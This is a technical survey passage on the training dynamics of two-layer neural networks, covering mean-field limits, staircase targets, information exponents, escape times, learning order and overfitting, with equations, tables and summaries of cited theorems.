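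Symmetry causes this. Flipping the signs of x₂ and x₃ together changes neither the target nor the distribution of the data, and it leaves a neuron with w₂ = w₃ = 0 unchanged. As explained earlier, exact gradients cannot move a neuron away from parameters that a symmetry leaves fixed. The problem arises because every neuron starts out symmetric, and a symmetric distribution of neurons would not be enough to cause it.

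Abbe and colleagues generalize the two examples. A target has the merged-staircase property if its products can be put in an order such that each one contains at most one coordinate that has not appeared before. Without this property, the limiting risk stays above a positive constant for every learning-rate schedule and every amount of weight decay. With it, the target is learnable for almost every choice of coefficients. The exceptions come, at least in part, from a different symmetry:

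| Target | Merged staircase? | Limiting risk |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | Yes | Can approach 0 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | No | At least 1 out of 2 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | No | At least 1 out of 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ | Yes | At least 1 out of 4 |

Swapping x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄ at the same time does not change the last target. Every neuron therefore keeps w₁ = w₂ and w₃ = w₄, so the network must give x₁x₃, x₁x₄, x₂x₃ and x₂x₄ the same coefficient. In the target, these coefficients are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The lowest risk the network can reach is 1, with every coefficient equal to ½.

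Some targets with such a swap, like x₁ + x₂, are still learnable. When the swap does prevent learning, changing the coefficients slightly can help. In simulations by Abbe and colleagues, the limiting equation failed to learn x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃ but succeeded after they changed the coefficients of x₂ and x₃ to 0.99 and 1.01.

The positive result for general merged staircases relies on a modified training procedure that trains only the hidden weights first and then only the output weights, which makes the second phase a linear problem. The main theorem also uses an activation that equals (1 + z)^L for z between −1 and 1, with L = 2^(8k), or about 17 million for k = 3. An extension covers generic smooth activations under a technical condition.

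Ordinary training behaved much the same in an experiment where Abbe and colleagues trained both layers together on a four-step staircase, with d = 100, 100 neurons and batches of 150 examples. The test error followed the limiting equation's prediction until convergence.

The distinction between staircases and other targets is specific to networks that learn features. Any linear method, such as regression with a fixed kernel, needs on the order of d³ examples to learn either x₁x₂x₃ or the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. A network that learns features needs only order d examples for the staircase.

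### Gaussian inputs have no preferred coordinates

Counting new coordinates makes sense for binary inputs, which have natural axes, but Gaussian inputs have none. The product x₁x₂ introduces two coordinates at once. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns it into (x₁² − x₂²)/2, and each term then introduces only one.

Chen and Ge (2024), in *Mean-Field Analysis for Learning Subspace-Sparse Polynomials with Gaussian Input*, replace the count with a condition on subspaces. Let S be a subspace of H, and let w_S and x_S be the parts of w and x in S. Then

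dw_S/dt = a E[(y − f(x)) σ′(w·x) x_S].

If w_S = 0 for every neuron, then neither f(x) nor σ′(w·x) depends on x_S. The term with f averages to zero, and only a E[y σ′(w·x) x_S] remains. If that vanishes too, all neurons stay perpendicular to S. Chen and Ge say that the target has the reflective property with respect to S and σ if

E[y σ′(c + v·x) x_S] = 0

for every number c and every vector v in H that is perpendicular to S. The target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has this property when S is spanned by the second and third coordinates, as in the binary case. Rotating the axes makes no difference.

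Real initial weights are not exactly perpendicular to S, but in high dimension they come close. If the weight vectors start as Gaussians with variance 1/d per coordinate, setting w_S to zero moves their distribution by a squared Wasserstein distance of at most k/d. Over a fixed time this can change the output only slightly. Theorem 3.4 concludes that, for bounded smooth activations and output weights that start symmetric about zero, the risk up to any fixed time T stays above

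E[(y − ȳ)²] − C/√d,

where ȳ is the average of y over x_S, and C depends on T but not on d. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, ȳ is x₁ and the first term is 1, the same floor as for binary inputs.

The reflective property also depends on the activation. With σ(z) = z, even the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has this property, since σ′ is constant and a linear network can't represent products. For sufficiently expressive activations, Chen and Ge relate their condition to an earlier one, which requires a learnable target to have a suitable form of the staircase property in every orthonormal basis.

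In the other direction, they follow a single weight vector that starts at zero and moves as if the network's output were always zero:

dw/dt = E[y σ′(w·x) x].

Chen and Ge prove that the risk can fall to zero exponentially fast, at a rate that does not depend on d, if the Taylor expansion of this path, up to some order, does not lie in any proper subspace of H. For a staircase of k products, the coordinates of the path grow like t, t², t⁴ and so on, which satisfies this condition for suitable activations.

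Their procedure is even further from ordinary training than the one for binary inputs. They train the hidden weights with the output weights fixed, repeat this k times independently and average the resulting weight vectors. They then reset the output weights to zero, switch to the activation (1 + z)ⁿ, where n is the degree of the target, and train only the output weights. The averaging is necessary because polynomials of real variables include powers such as x₁², while for binary inputs x₁² equals 1.

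### Blocked only for a fixed time

These negative results hold when d grows while the training time stays fixed. At any finite d, the relevant weights start near zero but not exactly at it, and a neuron can eventually escape. The quadratic target of the previous section, ((q·x)² − 1)/√2, has the reflective property with respect to the line through q, yet the network learns it after a time of about ¼ ln d. This time exceeds any fixed T once d is large enough. The target |x_H| behaves similarly, because for fixed k and growing d the neurons start at angles ever closer to 90 degrees from H, where the pull towards H vanishes.

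In simulations by Abbe and colleagues, stochastic gradient descent escaped after roughly d² examples when the staircase lacked one step, and after roughly d^2.7 when it lacked two. The limiting equation stayed trapped in both cases.

For the same reason, there is no conflict with the global convergence theorem of Chizat and Bach, which requires initial neurons in every direction and lets time go to infinity. There is also no conflict with the result of Suzuki and colleagues on sparse parity, which covers products such as x₁x₂x₃, because their guarantee allows exponentially many steps in d and their training reuses the same examples throughout. Chen and Ge warn that their lower bound may not apply when training reuses examples.

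## How long does the reduced system take to learn, and in what order?

When the target depends on a single input direction, the time neurons take to escape their nearly perpendicular start depends mainly on one integer, the information exponent.

### The information exponent

Expand the link function and the activation in Hermite polynomials:

h(z) = Σ hₖ Heₖ(z)/√(k!), σ(z) = Σ σₖ Heₖ(z)/√(k!).

The first few Hermite polynomials are He₀ = 1, He₁ = z, He₂ = z² − 1, He₃ = z³ − 3z and He₄ = z⁴ − 6z² + 3. Dividing Heₖ by √(k!) gives it a mean square of 1 when z is a standard Gaussian variable. The information exponent of h is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which the coefficient hₖ is not zero. The term comes from *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020).

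The exponent is 1 for ReLU and the sigmoid, and 2 for z² and |z|. Small changes to a function can change its exponent. For example, z³ has exponent 1 because z³ = He₃ + 3He₁, but z³ − 3z = He₃ has exponent 3. A coefficient can also vanish by coincidence. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) gives the example z² exp(−z²), which has exponent 4. Its second coefficient is proportional to the average of (z⁴ − z²) exp(−z²) over a standard Gaussian. This average is zero because the factor exp(−z²) reduces the Gaussian's variance to 1/3, and at that variance z⁴ and z² both average 1/3.

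To see how the exponent affects training, fix the output weights at 1 again. The Hermite identity used earlier gives V = −Σ hₖσₖsᵏ. While the alignments are small, the interaction between neurons hardly matters, so

ds/dt ≈ (1−s²) Σ k hₖσₖ s^(k−1).

For small s the lowest power dominates, which leaves

ds/dt ≈ c s^(k−1), with c = k hₖσₖ.

Strictly, k is now the lowest positive degree that h and σ share. If they share none, as with h = z² − 1 and σ = z, the target exerts no pull. We assume below that c is positive and that k is the information exponent.

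### Escape times

A typical neuron starts at s₀ = 1/√d. For k = 1 it moves at constant speed and reaches an alignment of order one after a time of about 1/c. For k = 2 its alignment grows like exp(ct), so the escape takes a time of (ln √d)/c. For k above 2, separating the variables gives

1/s₀^(k−2) − 1/s^(k−2) = (k−2)ct.

The second term becomes negligible once s is much larger than s₀, so the escape time is about d^((k−2)/2)/((k−2)c).

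| Exponent k | Escape time | For d = 1,024 | For d = 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/c | 1/c | 1/c |
| 2 | (ln d)/(2c) | 3.5/c | 6.9/c |
| 3 | √d/c | 32/c | 1,024/c |
| 4 | d/(2c) | 512/c | 524,288/c |

For the quadratic target solved earlier, c = 2, and the formula reproduces the escape time of ¼ ln d.

For high exponents, nearly all of the escape time passes without visible progress. With k = 4 and d = 1,024, a neuron takes three-quarters of that time to double its alignment from 0.03 to 0.06. Going from 0.25 to order one takes only about 8/c. The width a network needs to follow the mean-field equation for this long is a separate problem.

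### From time to examples

Stochastic gradient descent needs many more steps than one would expect from these times, because noise limits the step size. Suppose a single neuron trains on αd examples, using each once, with steps of size δ/d. The elapsed training time is αδ, so escape requires αδ to be at least about d^((k−2)/2). Each example also shifts s by a random amount of about δ/d. Over αd steps these shifts add up to about δ√(α/d), which must not exceed the initial alignment of 1/√d, so αδ² can be at most about 1. Together, the two conditions require α to be at least about d^(k−2), which means at least about d^(k−1) examples in total.

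Ben Arous and colleagues prove that, for k of 3 or more, this number, d^(k−1), is necessary and sufficient up to logarithmic factors. For k = 4 and d = 1,024, it is about a billion. The number is of order d for k = 1 and roughly d log d for k = 2. The theorems cover one neuron that starts with positive alignment, and they assume that gradient flow from any such start reaches the target direction.

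After escaping, the neuron needs only on the order of d more examples, whatever the exponent. In experiments with d = 3,000 and the link function z³ − 3z, the escape used almost all the examples in runs of 90 million. Training that started at s = 0.5 converged rapidly in runs of 1.5 million examples.

These long escapes depend on the training method as well as the target. For instance, squaring the labels of z³ − 3z produces a function with information exponent 2. The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. According to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), it is 2 for even polynomials and 1 for all others, and a method that transforms the labels can learn polynomial link functions from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (2023) smooths the loss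 instead, which also reduces the number of examples needed when k is at least 3.

### Which neurons leave first, and which may never leave

A neuron's initial alignment is Z/√d, where Z is roughly standard Gaussian. For k = 2, as in the quadratic example, neurons with small |Z| lag only slightly. For k = 4, the escape time is d/(2cZ²), so a neuron with |Z| = 0.1 takes 100 times as long to escape as one with |Z| = 1.

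If c stayed constant, about 32% of the neurons in an infinitely wide network with d = 1,024 and k = 4 would have escaped by time 512/c, and 92% by time 51,200/c. The pull actually weakens as the network fits the target, which delays the slowest neurons further.

The sign of s matters as well. If k is even, s^(k−1) has the same sign as s, and neurons on both sides move away from zero. If k is odd and at least 3, s^(k−1) is never negative, so neurons with positive alignment escape while those with negative alignment drift towards zero. For k = 3 their alignment shrinks like

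|s| = |s₀|/(1 + c|s₀|t),

which never reaches zero. Half the neurons therefore stay stuck near the perpendicular. This does not happen for k = 1, because the velocity at s = 0 is then c, and neurons pass straight through.

When k = 2, an activation that is not an even function can still trap half the neurons. Suppose h₂σ₂ = 0.3, h₃σ₃ = 0.4, and all other products are zero. Apart from the factor 1 − s², the pull of the target is then 0.6s + 1.2s². Neurons that start with positive alignment go to s = 1, but those that start with negative alignment stop at s = −0.5. The interaction between neurons changes these coefficients during training, which may free the trapped neurons. With an even activation, σ₃ = 0, so neurons with negative alignment mirror those with positive alignment.

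### Learning one degree at a time

Training the output weights adds a second way to escape, because a negative output weight reverses a neuron's motion. It can also produce plateaus that have nothing to do with dimension. Berthier, Montanari and Zhou, in *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*, analyse this case for Gaussian inputs and weight vectors of length 1. The output weights train faster than the hidden weights by a factor 1/ε, where ε is a small number. (In the earlier error bounds, ε stood for the time covered by one step.)

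As N and d grow, the pair (a, s) is enough to describe a neuron, because the inner product of two weight vectors approaches ss′. Let mₖ be the average of a sᵏ over all neurons, and let eₖ = hₖ − σₖmₖ be the remaining error in degree k. Then

ε da/dt = Σ σₖ sᵏ eₖ,

ds/dt = a(1−s²) Σ k σₖ s^(k−1) eₖ,

R = Σ eₖ².

For a target with several directions, the same equations hold with a vector of alignments in place of s.

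In this limit every neuron starts at exactly s = 0. Only the linear term can move it from there, so h₁ and σ₁ must both be non-zero, and the information exponent is 1. The neurons then escape in a time that does not depend on d. The plateaus arise because a and s change at different speeds.

The reduced system learns the constant term first. While s is near zero, the average output weight approaches h₀/σ₀ at the rate σ₀²/ε, so this stage takes a time of order ε.

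Next, consider how far each output weight deviates from the average. As long as a and s have had little effect on the linear error, these deviations follow

ε da/dt = σ₁h₁ s, ds/dt = σ₁h₁ a.

Each variable drives the other, so both grow like exp(|σ₁h₁|t/√ε), and |s| soon equals √ε |a|. The network has learned the linear part when the average of a s is of order one. This average starts growing from about √ε, at twice the rate of a or s. It therefore reaches order one at

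t ≈ √ε log(1/ε) / (4|σ₁h₁|).

By then a is of order ε^(−1/4) and s is of order ε^(1/4). The neurons are still almost perpendicular to q, but their large output weights compensate for the small s.

Berthier and colleagues propose that the pattern repeats for higher degrees. Suppose the network has learned all degrees below l, with a of order ε^(−(l−1)/(2l)) and s of order ε^(1/(2l)). The degree-l term then makes s grow at a relative rate of order a s^(l−2), which is ε^(−1/(2l)). Learning degree l therefore takes time of order ε^(1/(2l)), although most of the drop in risk happens within a much shorter window of order ε^(1/(l+1)). They call this sequence the canonical learning order.

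| Component | Time when learned | For ε = 10⁻⁶ | Typical alignment afterwards | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | ε | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | Proved |
| Linear | √ε log(1/ε)/(4\|σ₁h₁\|) | 0.0035 | 0.03 | Proved |
| Quadratic | ε^(1/4) | 0.03 | 0.1 | Conjectured |
| Cubic | ε^(1/6) | 0.1 | 0.2 | Conjectured |

The numerical values assume |σ₁h₁| = 1 and set all unknown constants to 1. Under these assumptions, the later stages are hard to observe because they are close together in time unless ε is extremely small. The cubic time is only ε^(−1/12) times the quadratic time, so a tenfold gap needs ε = 10⁻¹². A tenfold gap between the cubic and quartic times needs ε = 10⁻²⁴. Berthier and colleagues simulated the reduced equations for ten ReLU neurons and a quadratic target. They saw separate constant, linear and quadratic stages at ε = 10⁻⁶, but found that simulating higher degrees required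 too much computation. They also compared the reduced equations with an actual network at ε = 1 and ε = 10⁻³. The risk curves were close for 10 neurons and much closer for 50.

### What is proved about this order

Berthier and colleagues prove that the error from reducing the system to pairs (a, s) vanishes over any fixed time as N and d grow. They derive the constant and linear stages by matched asymptotic expansions, a standard but non-rigorous technique for solving the equations approximately on each time scale and joining the solutions. For degrees of 2 and above, they prove the time scale only in a simplified model that keeps a single degree l and assumes that a and s have the expected sizes after the earlier stages.

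Neurons can get stuck even in this simplified model. While s is small, the model's equations conserve s² − lεa². If the product a·sˡ has the wrong sign to reduce the error, both |a| and |s| shrink. When s² is larger than lεa², the output weight a reaches zero first and changes sign, and the neuron starts to reduce the error. Otherwise s goes to zero, and the neuron contributes nothing more to learning.

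The order can also fail because of the target or the activation. If σₖ = 0 but hₖ ≠ 0, the network never learns degree k. The order fails too if h₀ and h₁ are both zero, because the neurons then cannot leave s = 0 in this limit. Berthier and colleagues expect that it might fail whenever hₖ = 0 for some k ≥ 1.

Gerbelot and Mourrat (2026), in *Singular perturbations and hierarchical learning in two-layer neural networks*, rigorously proved the first two stages. They assume that the coefficients hₖ and σₖ are all positive, that the initial output weights are bounded, and that every alignment starts at zero. For small enough ε, the solution stays close to an explicit curve throughout both stages, and the linear stage occurs at the predicted time, including the constant ¼. Learning the constant term to a precision near ε takes about ε log(1/ε)/σ₀², slightly longer than the order-ε time needed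 for a rough fit.

The analysis of the quadratic stage covers only its onset, in a truncated system that drops the cubic and higher terms. It shows that the simplified one-degree model leaves out an essential effect, the influence of what the network has already learned. The previous calculation suggests why. After the linear stage, s² ≈ εa², which is less than 2εa². With positive coefficients, neurons with large positive a and s would then grow in the one-degree model, while those with large negative a and s would become perpendicular to q. That would change the averages of a and of the product a s, and spoil the fit of the constant and linear terms. In the full equations, any such error produces a restoring force as large as the quadratic pull.

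Gerbelot and Mourrat's more accurate approximation holds both averages fixed while the quadratic term acts. In their simulations with ε = 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, it stayed much closer to the truncated system than the one-degree model, whose predicted rapid growth came too early. A small fraction of the neurons grew very large, and the rest shifted in a way that preserved the constant and linear fits. These results do not refute the predicted time of order ε^(1/4), but a proof would have to account for this interaction. The results also concern only the infinite limit, and Gerbelot and Mourrat note that the available error bounds would require N and d to grow exponentially with 1/ε.

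Berthier and colleagues prove that if the canonical order holds, then for fixed ε and a fixed target risk, stochastic gradient descent needs a number of examples proportional to d and a network whose width does not grow with d. Kernel training needs many more than dˡ examples to learn the degree-l part.

### The older reduction at fixed width

Physicists had reduced the training of two-layer networks to a few variables long before the mean-field theory, by keeping the width fixed and letting d grow. In their teacher–student setting, a small network with weight vectors v₁, …, v_M (the teacher) generates the labels, and the trained network (the student) has N neurons. The inputs are Gaussian. In the 1990s, Biehl and Schwarze, Saad and Solla, and others derived closed equations for the inner products

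Qᵢⱼ = wᵢ·wⱼ and Sᵢₙ = wᵢ·vₙ,

which they called order parameters.

The equations close because both networks depend on x only through the numbers wᵢ·x and vₙ·x. These are jointly Gaussian, and their covariances are exactly the inner products Q and S, together with the fixed ones among the teacher's vectors. To see how Q changes, write one training step as wᵢ ← wᵢ + 2η gᵢ x, with gᵢ = aᵢ(y − f(x)) σ′(wᵢ·x). It changes Qᵢⱼ by

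2η(gᵢ wⱼ·x + gⱼ wᵢ·x) + 4η² gᵢgⱼ |x|².

The first part is ordinary gradient descent. In the second part, |x|² is about d, so this part contributes 2ηd E[gᵢgⱼ] per unit of training time. If η is of order 1/d, this noise term stays finite as d grows.

*Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (Goldt, Advani and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for bounded, smooth activations and a fixed number of neurons, the order parameters stay on average within C(T)/√d of the deterministic solution of these equations for up to Td steps. In one experiment, the student and teacher each have four neurons and 784 inputs. The student has 3,136 hidden weights, but 26 inner products describe its state. The risk falls to a long plateau on which every student neuron has roughly the same overlap with every teacher neuron. It drops again when the student neurons specialise, each aligning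 with a single teacher neuron.

The noise term can also change where training ends. When the labels are noisy and only the hidden weights train, Goldt and colleagues find that the final error of a sigmoidal student is proportional, for small noise and small steps, to

η (L + M/√3),

where L = N − M is the number of surplus neurons. With M = 4, going from four student neurons to eight multiplies the error by 2.7. Here the output is a sum over neurons instead of an average. In the mean-field limit the step size goes to zero, and this excess error disappears.

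### When the two descriptions agree

Arnaboldi and colleagues show in *From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs* that both descriptions follow from the same equations for the order parameters. These equations are accurate over a fixed time when each step covers little training time, which a large dimension, a large width or a small learning rate can each ensure. Given the initial inner products, the dimension d appears only in the noise term. If 2ηd is also small, this term is negligible and the inner products follow gradient flow. The dimension then matters only through the initial overlaps with the teacher, which are of order 1/√d.

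The mean-field description also replaces sums over neurons with averages over a density, which requires a large width and neurons that start independently. For a single target direction and large d, Qᵢⱼ is close to sᵢsⱼ for two different neurons, so it doesn't need to be tracked separately. Berthier and colleagues bound the resulting mean-square error in (a, s) by C(T)/N. The saving is large for wide networks, since 1,000 neurons have 499,500 inner products between different neurons but only 1,000 alignments.

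When the network is narrow, the inner products between neurons contain information that a density of alignments lacks. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) uses the order parameters to study poor local minima of ReLU networks. They integrated the equations from 10,000 random starts for a teacher with 17 neurons. Students with 17 or 18 neurons often stopped at one of a few discrete levels of risk. With 19 neurons, most runs ended near zero risk.

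The levels correspond to the number of student neurons that point away from the teacher's vectors. The other neurons offset the resulting error, which cancels the gradient and holds the misaligned neurons in place. Extra student neurons destabilise minima with few misaligned neurons, but minima with more misaligned neurons can persist. Like all stationary points of finite networks, these minima are also fixed points of the mean-field equation, but a network that starts from a smooth density need not end at one of them.

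## What changes when the data are finite or not spherically symmetric?

The reduction to motion on a line assumes training on the exact population risk. Real training minimizes the empirical risk, the average squared error over n examples:

R̂(ρ) = (1/n) Σⱼ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ; ρ))².

Rotating a training set about q produces a different training set, so R̂ does not share the symmetry of R. The gradient of R̂ pushes each neuron slightly off the great circle it would otherwise follow. The one-dimensional description holds only while the accumulated error stays smaller than the alignment, which starts at about 1/√d.

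### The quadratic target with a finite sample

In the quadratic example, the link function and the activation are both (z² − 1)/√2. While the network's output is small, gradient flow on the empirical risk moves each neuron, apart from the projection onto the sphere, according to

dw/dt ≈ √2 M̂w, with M̂ = (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼ xⱼxⱼᵀ.

With unlimited data, M̂ equals √2 qqᵀ, and only the component of w along q grows. A finite sample adds a random part to M̂, and the neurons turn towards the leading eigenvector of M̂ instead of q.

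With d = 1,000 and n = 100,000, the eigenvalues of the random part reach about 0.25, compared with 1.41 for the signal. The alignments grow 32-fold in 1.7 units of time, during which the random part stretches no direction by more than a factor of about 2. The leading eigenvector is roughly 9 degrees from q. If n is only 1,000, the random part is larger than the signal, and most neurons turn towards directions specific to the sample.

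### Comparing the growth of the error with that of the signal

A proof for a whole network has to control this error for all neurons at once, along with the error from finite width. When the training time T is of order log d, the factor exp(KT) in the general approximation bounds is a power of d with an unknown exponent, so the bounds are too imprecise for a comparison with kernel methods. Mahankali and colleagues therefore compare the growth of the error directly with that of the alignment.

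They again pair each neuron with a twin that follows the infinite-width equation. If δ is the difference between the two, then

d|δ|²/dt = A + B + C.

A arises because the neuron and its twin are at different points, where the infinitely wide network would give them different velocities. B comes from having N neurons, and C from having n examples, instead of infinitely many.

In the first phase of training, while the alignments are small, A is at most about 4σ₂²|D₂||δ|². The squared alignment s² grows at the same relative rate, 4σ₂²|D₂|. In the worst case, δ points along q and the error grows by the same factor as the alignment, about √d up to logarithmic factors.

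B contains a feedback term that could amplify the error, because displaced neurons change the output and so displace each other. For a single neuron, this term can be as large as A. Averaged over all neurons, it can only reduce the error to leading order, because the risk is convex in ρ. This leading-order average is −2 times the mean squared difference between the two networks' outputs. The remainder is of order Δ³, where Δ is the root-mean-square distance between neurons and their twins.

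Ignoring logarithms and constants, the finite sample adds error at a rate of √(d/n), and the first phase amplifies it by up to √d, so the total error Δ can reach d/√n. The proof's bounds on the remaining sampling errors hold only if Δ stays below 1/√d, which requires a sample size n above d³. Finite width adds error at a rate of d/√N, and the same calculation gives N > d⁴.

The constant 4 in the bound on A is essential. If the proof overestimated the growth rate by a factor of two, the amplification would be d instead of √d, and the calculation would require d⁴ examples, which would eliminate the advantage over kernels.

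After the first phase the alignments no longer grow by a common factor, so Mahankali and colleagues use a cruder bound. This is enough because the remaining time is only a power of log log d, so for large enough d the extra amplification is smaller than any fixed positive power of d.

### Fewer examples than a kernel needs

Theorem 3.4 states the result for a finite network trained on a finite sample by projected gradient flow. Take any μ > 3 and suppose, up to logarithmic factors, that n is at least d^μ and N is at least d^(2.5+μ/2). Then with high probability the population risk falls to at most a constant times

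(σ₂² + σ₄²)/(log log d)².

For μ = 3.1, this means d^3.1 examples and a width of d^4.05. With d = 1,000, that would be about two billion examples and 1.4 trillion neurons, ignoring the logarithmic factors.

Theorem 3.5 extends this to projected gradient descent in discrete steps, provided the step size is below a sufficiently high inverse power of d. A crude argument is enough because, over a time of order log d, the error from finite steps grows by at most some power of d, which a small enough step size offsets. Smaller steps require more computing time but no additional examples.

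Theorem 3.6 gives the matching limit for kernels. An inner-product kernel K(x, x′) depends only on x·x′, and the kernel of lazy training has this form when the initial weights have no preferred direction. A kernel method predicts with a function

f(x) = Σⱼ βⱼ K(xⱼ, x).

If n is at most d⁴/(log d)⁶, then with probability at least ½ every choice of the coefficients βⱼ, even one made with knowledge of the target, leaves an error of at least ¾h₄².

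The fourth power comes from the dimension of the space of purely degree-4 functions on the sphere, which is about d⁴/24. An inner-product kernel weights all these functions equally, so n examples span n essentially random directions in this space and capture only a fraction of about 24n/d⁴ of the target's degree-4 part. The network avoids this problem because it can learn q from the degree-2 part of the target, and then has to learn the degree-4 part along only one direction.

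The theorems show that ordinary gradient descent on a wide network can learn an unknown direction and link function together, with fewer examples than any inner-product kernel needs.

The separation is asymptotic, though. The kernel bound d⁴/(log d)⁶ exceeds d^3.1 only when d is above about 500 million. The risk guarantee is also weak. The guaranteed risk is lower than that of a network that always outputs zero only if 1/log log d is below roughly γ₂, which for γ₂ = 0.1 requires a d with more than 9,500 digits.

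The theorems are also still restricted to quartic polynomials and an even link function. Mahankali and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to ReLU, whether the error can become arbitrarily small, and whether fewer than d³ examples are enough. Theorem 3.6 covers only kernels, and other algorithms can learn such targets from far fewer than d^3.1 examples.

### When the network begins to fit noise

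These theorems cover training only until the risk is low. If training continues on the same examples and the labels contain noise, a large enough network eventually fits the noise too. In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) worked out when this happens for Gaussian inputs and labels y = h(q·x) + noise, where the noise has standard deviation τ. They train both layers by gradient flow on the empirical risk, keeping each hidden weight vector at length 1. The number of examples per hidden weight, α = n/(Nd), stays fixed as the network grows.

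Their method is dynamical mean-field theory, which differs from the mean-field theory of the previous sections. Because training reuses examples, the current weights already depend on the examples used in the next update. The dynamics therefore have memory, and the theory tracks the inner products between weight vectors at different times. To make the equations manageable, Montanari and Urbani treat the network's error on each example as a Gaussian random function of the weights, with the correct mean and covariance. They solve the equations numerically and by non-rigorous expansions for large N.

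If the output weights start at order one, three time scales emerge:

| Training time | Training error | Test error | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of order 1 | Falls | Falls equally | Of order 1 |
| Much longer than 1, much shorter than N | Falls slowly | Roughly constant | Growing, but far below √N |
| Of order N or longer | Falls to zero | Rises | Of order √N |

The mean-field equation is accurate on the shortest time scale, during which the neurons align with q. If the link function matches the activation, the test error approaches τ², its lowest possible value.

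Fitting noise takes much longer because it requires large output weights. By a theorem of Bartlett from 1996, a network's output can correlate with pure noise by at most L ā √(d/n), where ā is the average size of the output weights and L depends on the activation. Fitting noise of size τ therefore requires

ā ≥ τ√(αN)/L.

For N = 10,000, α = τ = 0.3 and L = 1, the output weights must average at least 16. After the initial learning, they grow at first only in proportion to t/N, so the mean-field description should fail at times of order N. The numerical solutions do not determine exactly how the later growth scales with N.

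As the network fits the noise, it loses what it learned about q. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning. The alignments shrink to order 1/√N while the output weights grow to order √N. The product a s, which carries the linear part of the target, can then stay of order one, but a s² is only of order 1/√N, and the products for higher degrees are smaller still. The non-linear part of the target disappears from the output, and the test error becomes that of a fixed kernel method. The best time to stop training is therefore at the end of the initial learning.

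If the output weights start at order √N, the network does not learn features. It quickly finds the best linear fit. Its hidden weights then move far, but perpendicular to q, which lowers the training error without improving the test error. The network fits the non-linear part of the target exactly as if it were additional noise.

Montanari and Urbani compared the predictions with ordinary two-layer networks trained by stochastic gradient descent on 200-dimensional inputs, and found the same behaviour. They also proved part of the picture without the Gaussian approximation. Output weights grow at most linearly with time, so the gap between test and training error cannot open at once. Montanari (2025), in *Dynamical phenomena in nonlinear learning*, gives a later form of the bound. For n at least as large as both d and N, the gap is at most

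C (a₀ + a₁t)² √(d/n),

where a₀ bounds the initial output weights and C and a₁ do not depend on n, d or N. The gap thus stays small while t is much shorter than (n/d)^(1/4). In the example with N = 10,000 and α = 0.3, this quantity is about 7, whereas the non-rigorous theory puts the onset of overfitting at times of order 10,000. A companion theorem shows that the network follows the mean-field equation up to a time of order (log N)^(1/3) or (log(n/d))^(1/3), whichever is smaller.

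Width does not appear in the bound on the gap. The prediction that larger networks overfit later assumes a fixed α, so a network twice as wide is also trained on twice as many examples. IPhT's *A scenario for learning in overparametrized neural networks* (2025), a summary from Urbani's institute, presents the separation of time scales as a robust explanation of why huge networks work. But the comparison behind this explanation does not show that widening a network delays overfitting on a fixed training set.

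### When inputs vary more in some directions

Even with unlimited data, the reduction fails if the input distribution is not symmetric. If the inputs are Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, a rotation or reflection leaves their distribution unchanged only if it commutes with Σ. When all the eigenvalues of Σ differ, the only such transformations flip signs along the eigenvectors, and these do not reduce the number of variables.

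One can restore the symmetry of the data by writing x = Σ^(1/2)z with z standard Gaussian. A neuron then responds to v·z, with v = Σ^(1/2)w. But gradient flow for w becomes

dv/dt = −Σ∇Ψ,

with the gradient taken with respect to v. The asymmetry has moved from the data to the training rule, which now favours directions of high variance. Some symmetry survives if Σ has only a few special directions. If the variance is higher along one direction and equal along all others, rotations that fix both that direction and q still leave the problem unchanged.

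Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and Erdogdu (2024), in *Learning Multi-Index Models with Neural Networks via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, do without symmetry. They train with added noise, and their guarantee depends on an effective dimension. For orthonormal target directions u₁, …, u_k, it is

d_eff = tr(Σ) / [(1/k) Σᵢ uᵢᵀΣuᵢ],

the total variance of the inputs divided by the average variance along the target directions. It equals d when all directions have the same variance.

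Suppose the inputs have variance 1 in one direction and 0.01 in each of 1,000 others. If the target depends on the high-variance direction, d_eff is 11. If it depends on one of the others, d_eff is 1,100, slightly more than the actual dimension, because most of the variation in the inputs is then irrelevant to the target.

Theorem 3 of the paper shows that a number of examples proportional to d_eff, up to logarithmic factors, is enough to bring the risk close to its minimum. It covers any fixed number of target directions and any link function that is not too steep, whatever its information exponent. The inputs can be non-Gaussian if their tails are about as light as a Gaussian's. The loss must have bounded slope, which excludes the squared error. For comparison, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues cite a bound by Bach of order d^((k+3)/2) for k directions, which is d² for a single direction.

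The amount of computation required is much higher. Corollary 4 requires a width and a number of steps of order d exp(d_eff), with further logarithmic factors in the exponent. The exponential arises for the same reason as in the earlier bounds for noisy training, with d_eff in place of the number of parameters. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is about 60,000 for d_eff = 11 and impractically large for d_eff = 1,000. Methods that fix the neurons on a grid would not benefit from a low d_eff.

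A few strong directions in the data help only if they overlap enough with the target directions. Suppose one direction has d^p times the variance of the others, with p between 0 and 1, and its overlap with the target directions is of order d^(−r). Then d_eff is of order d^(1−p+2r) if p > 2r, and of order d otherwise. A direction chosen at random has r = ½, so it does not reduce the order of d_eff.

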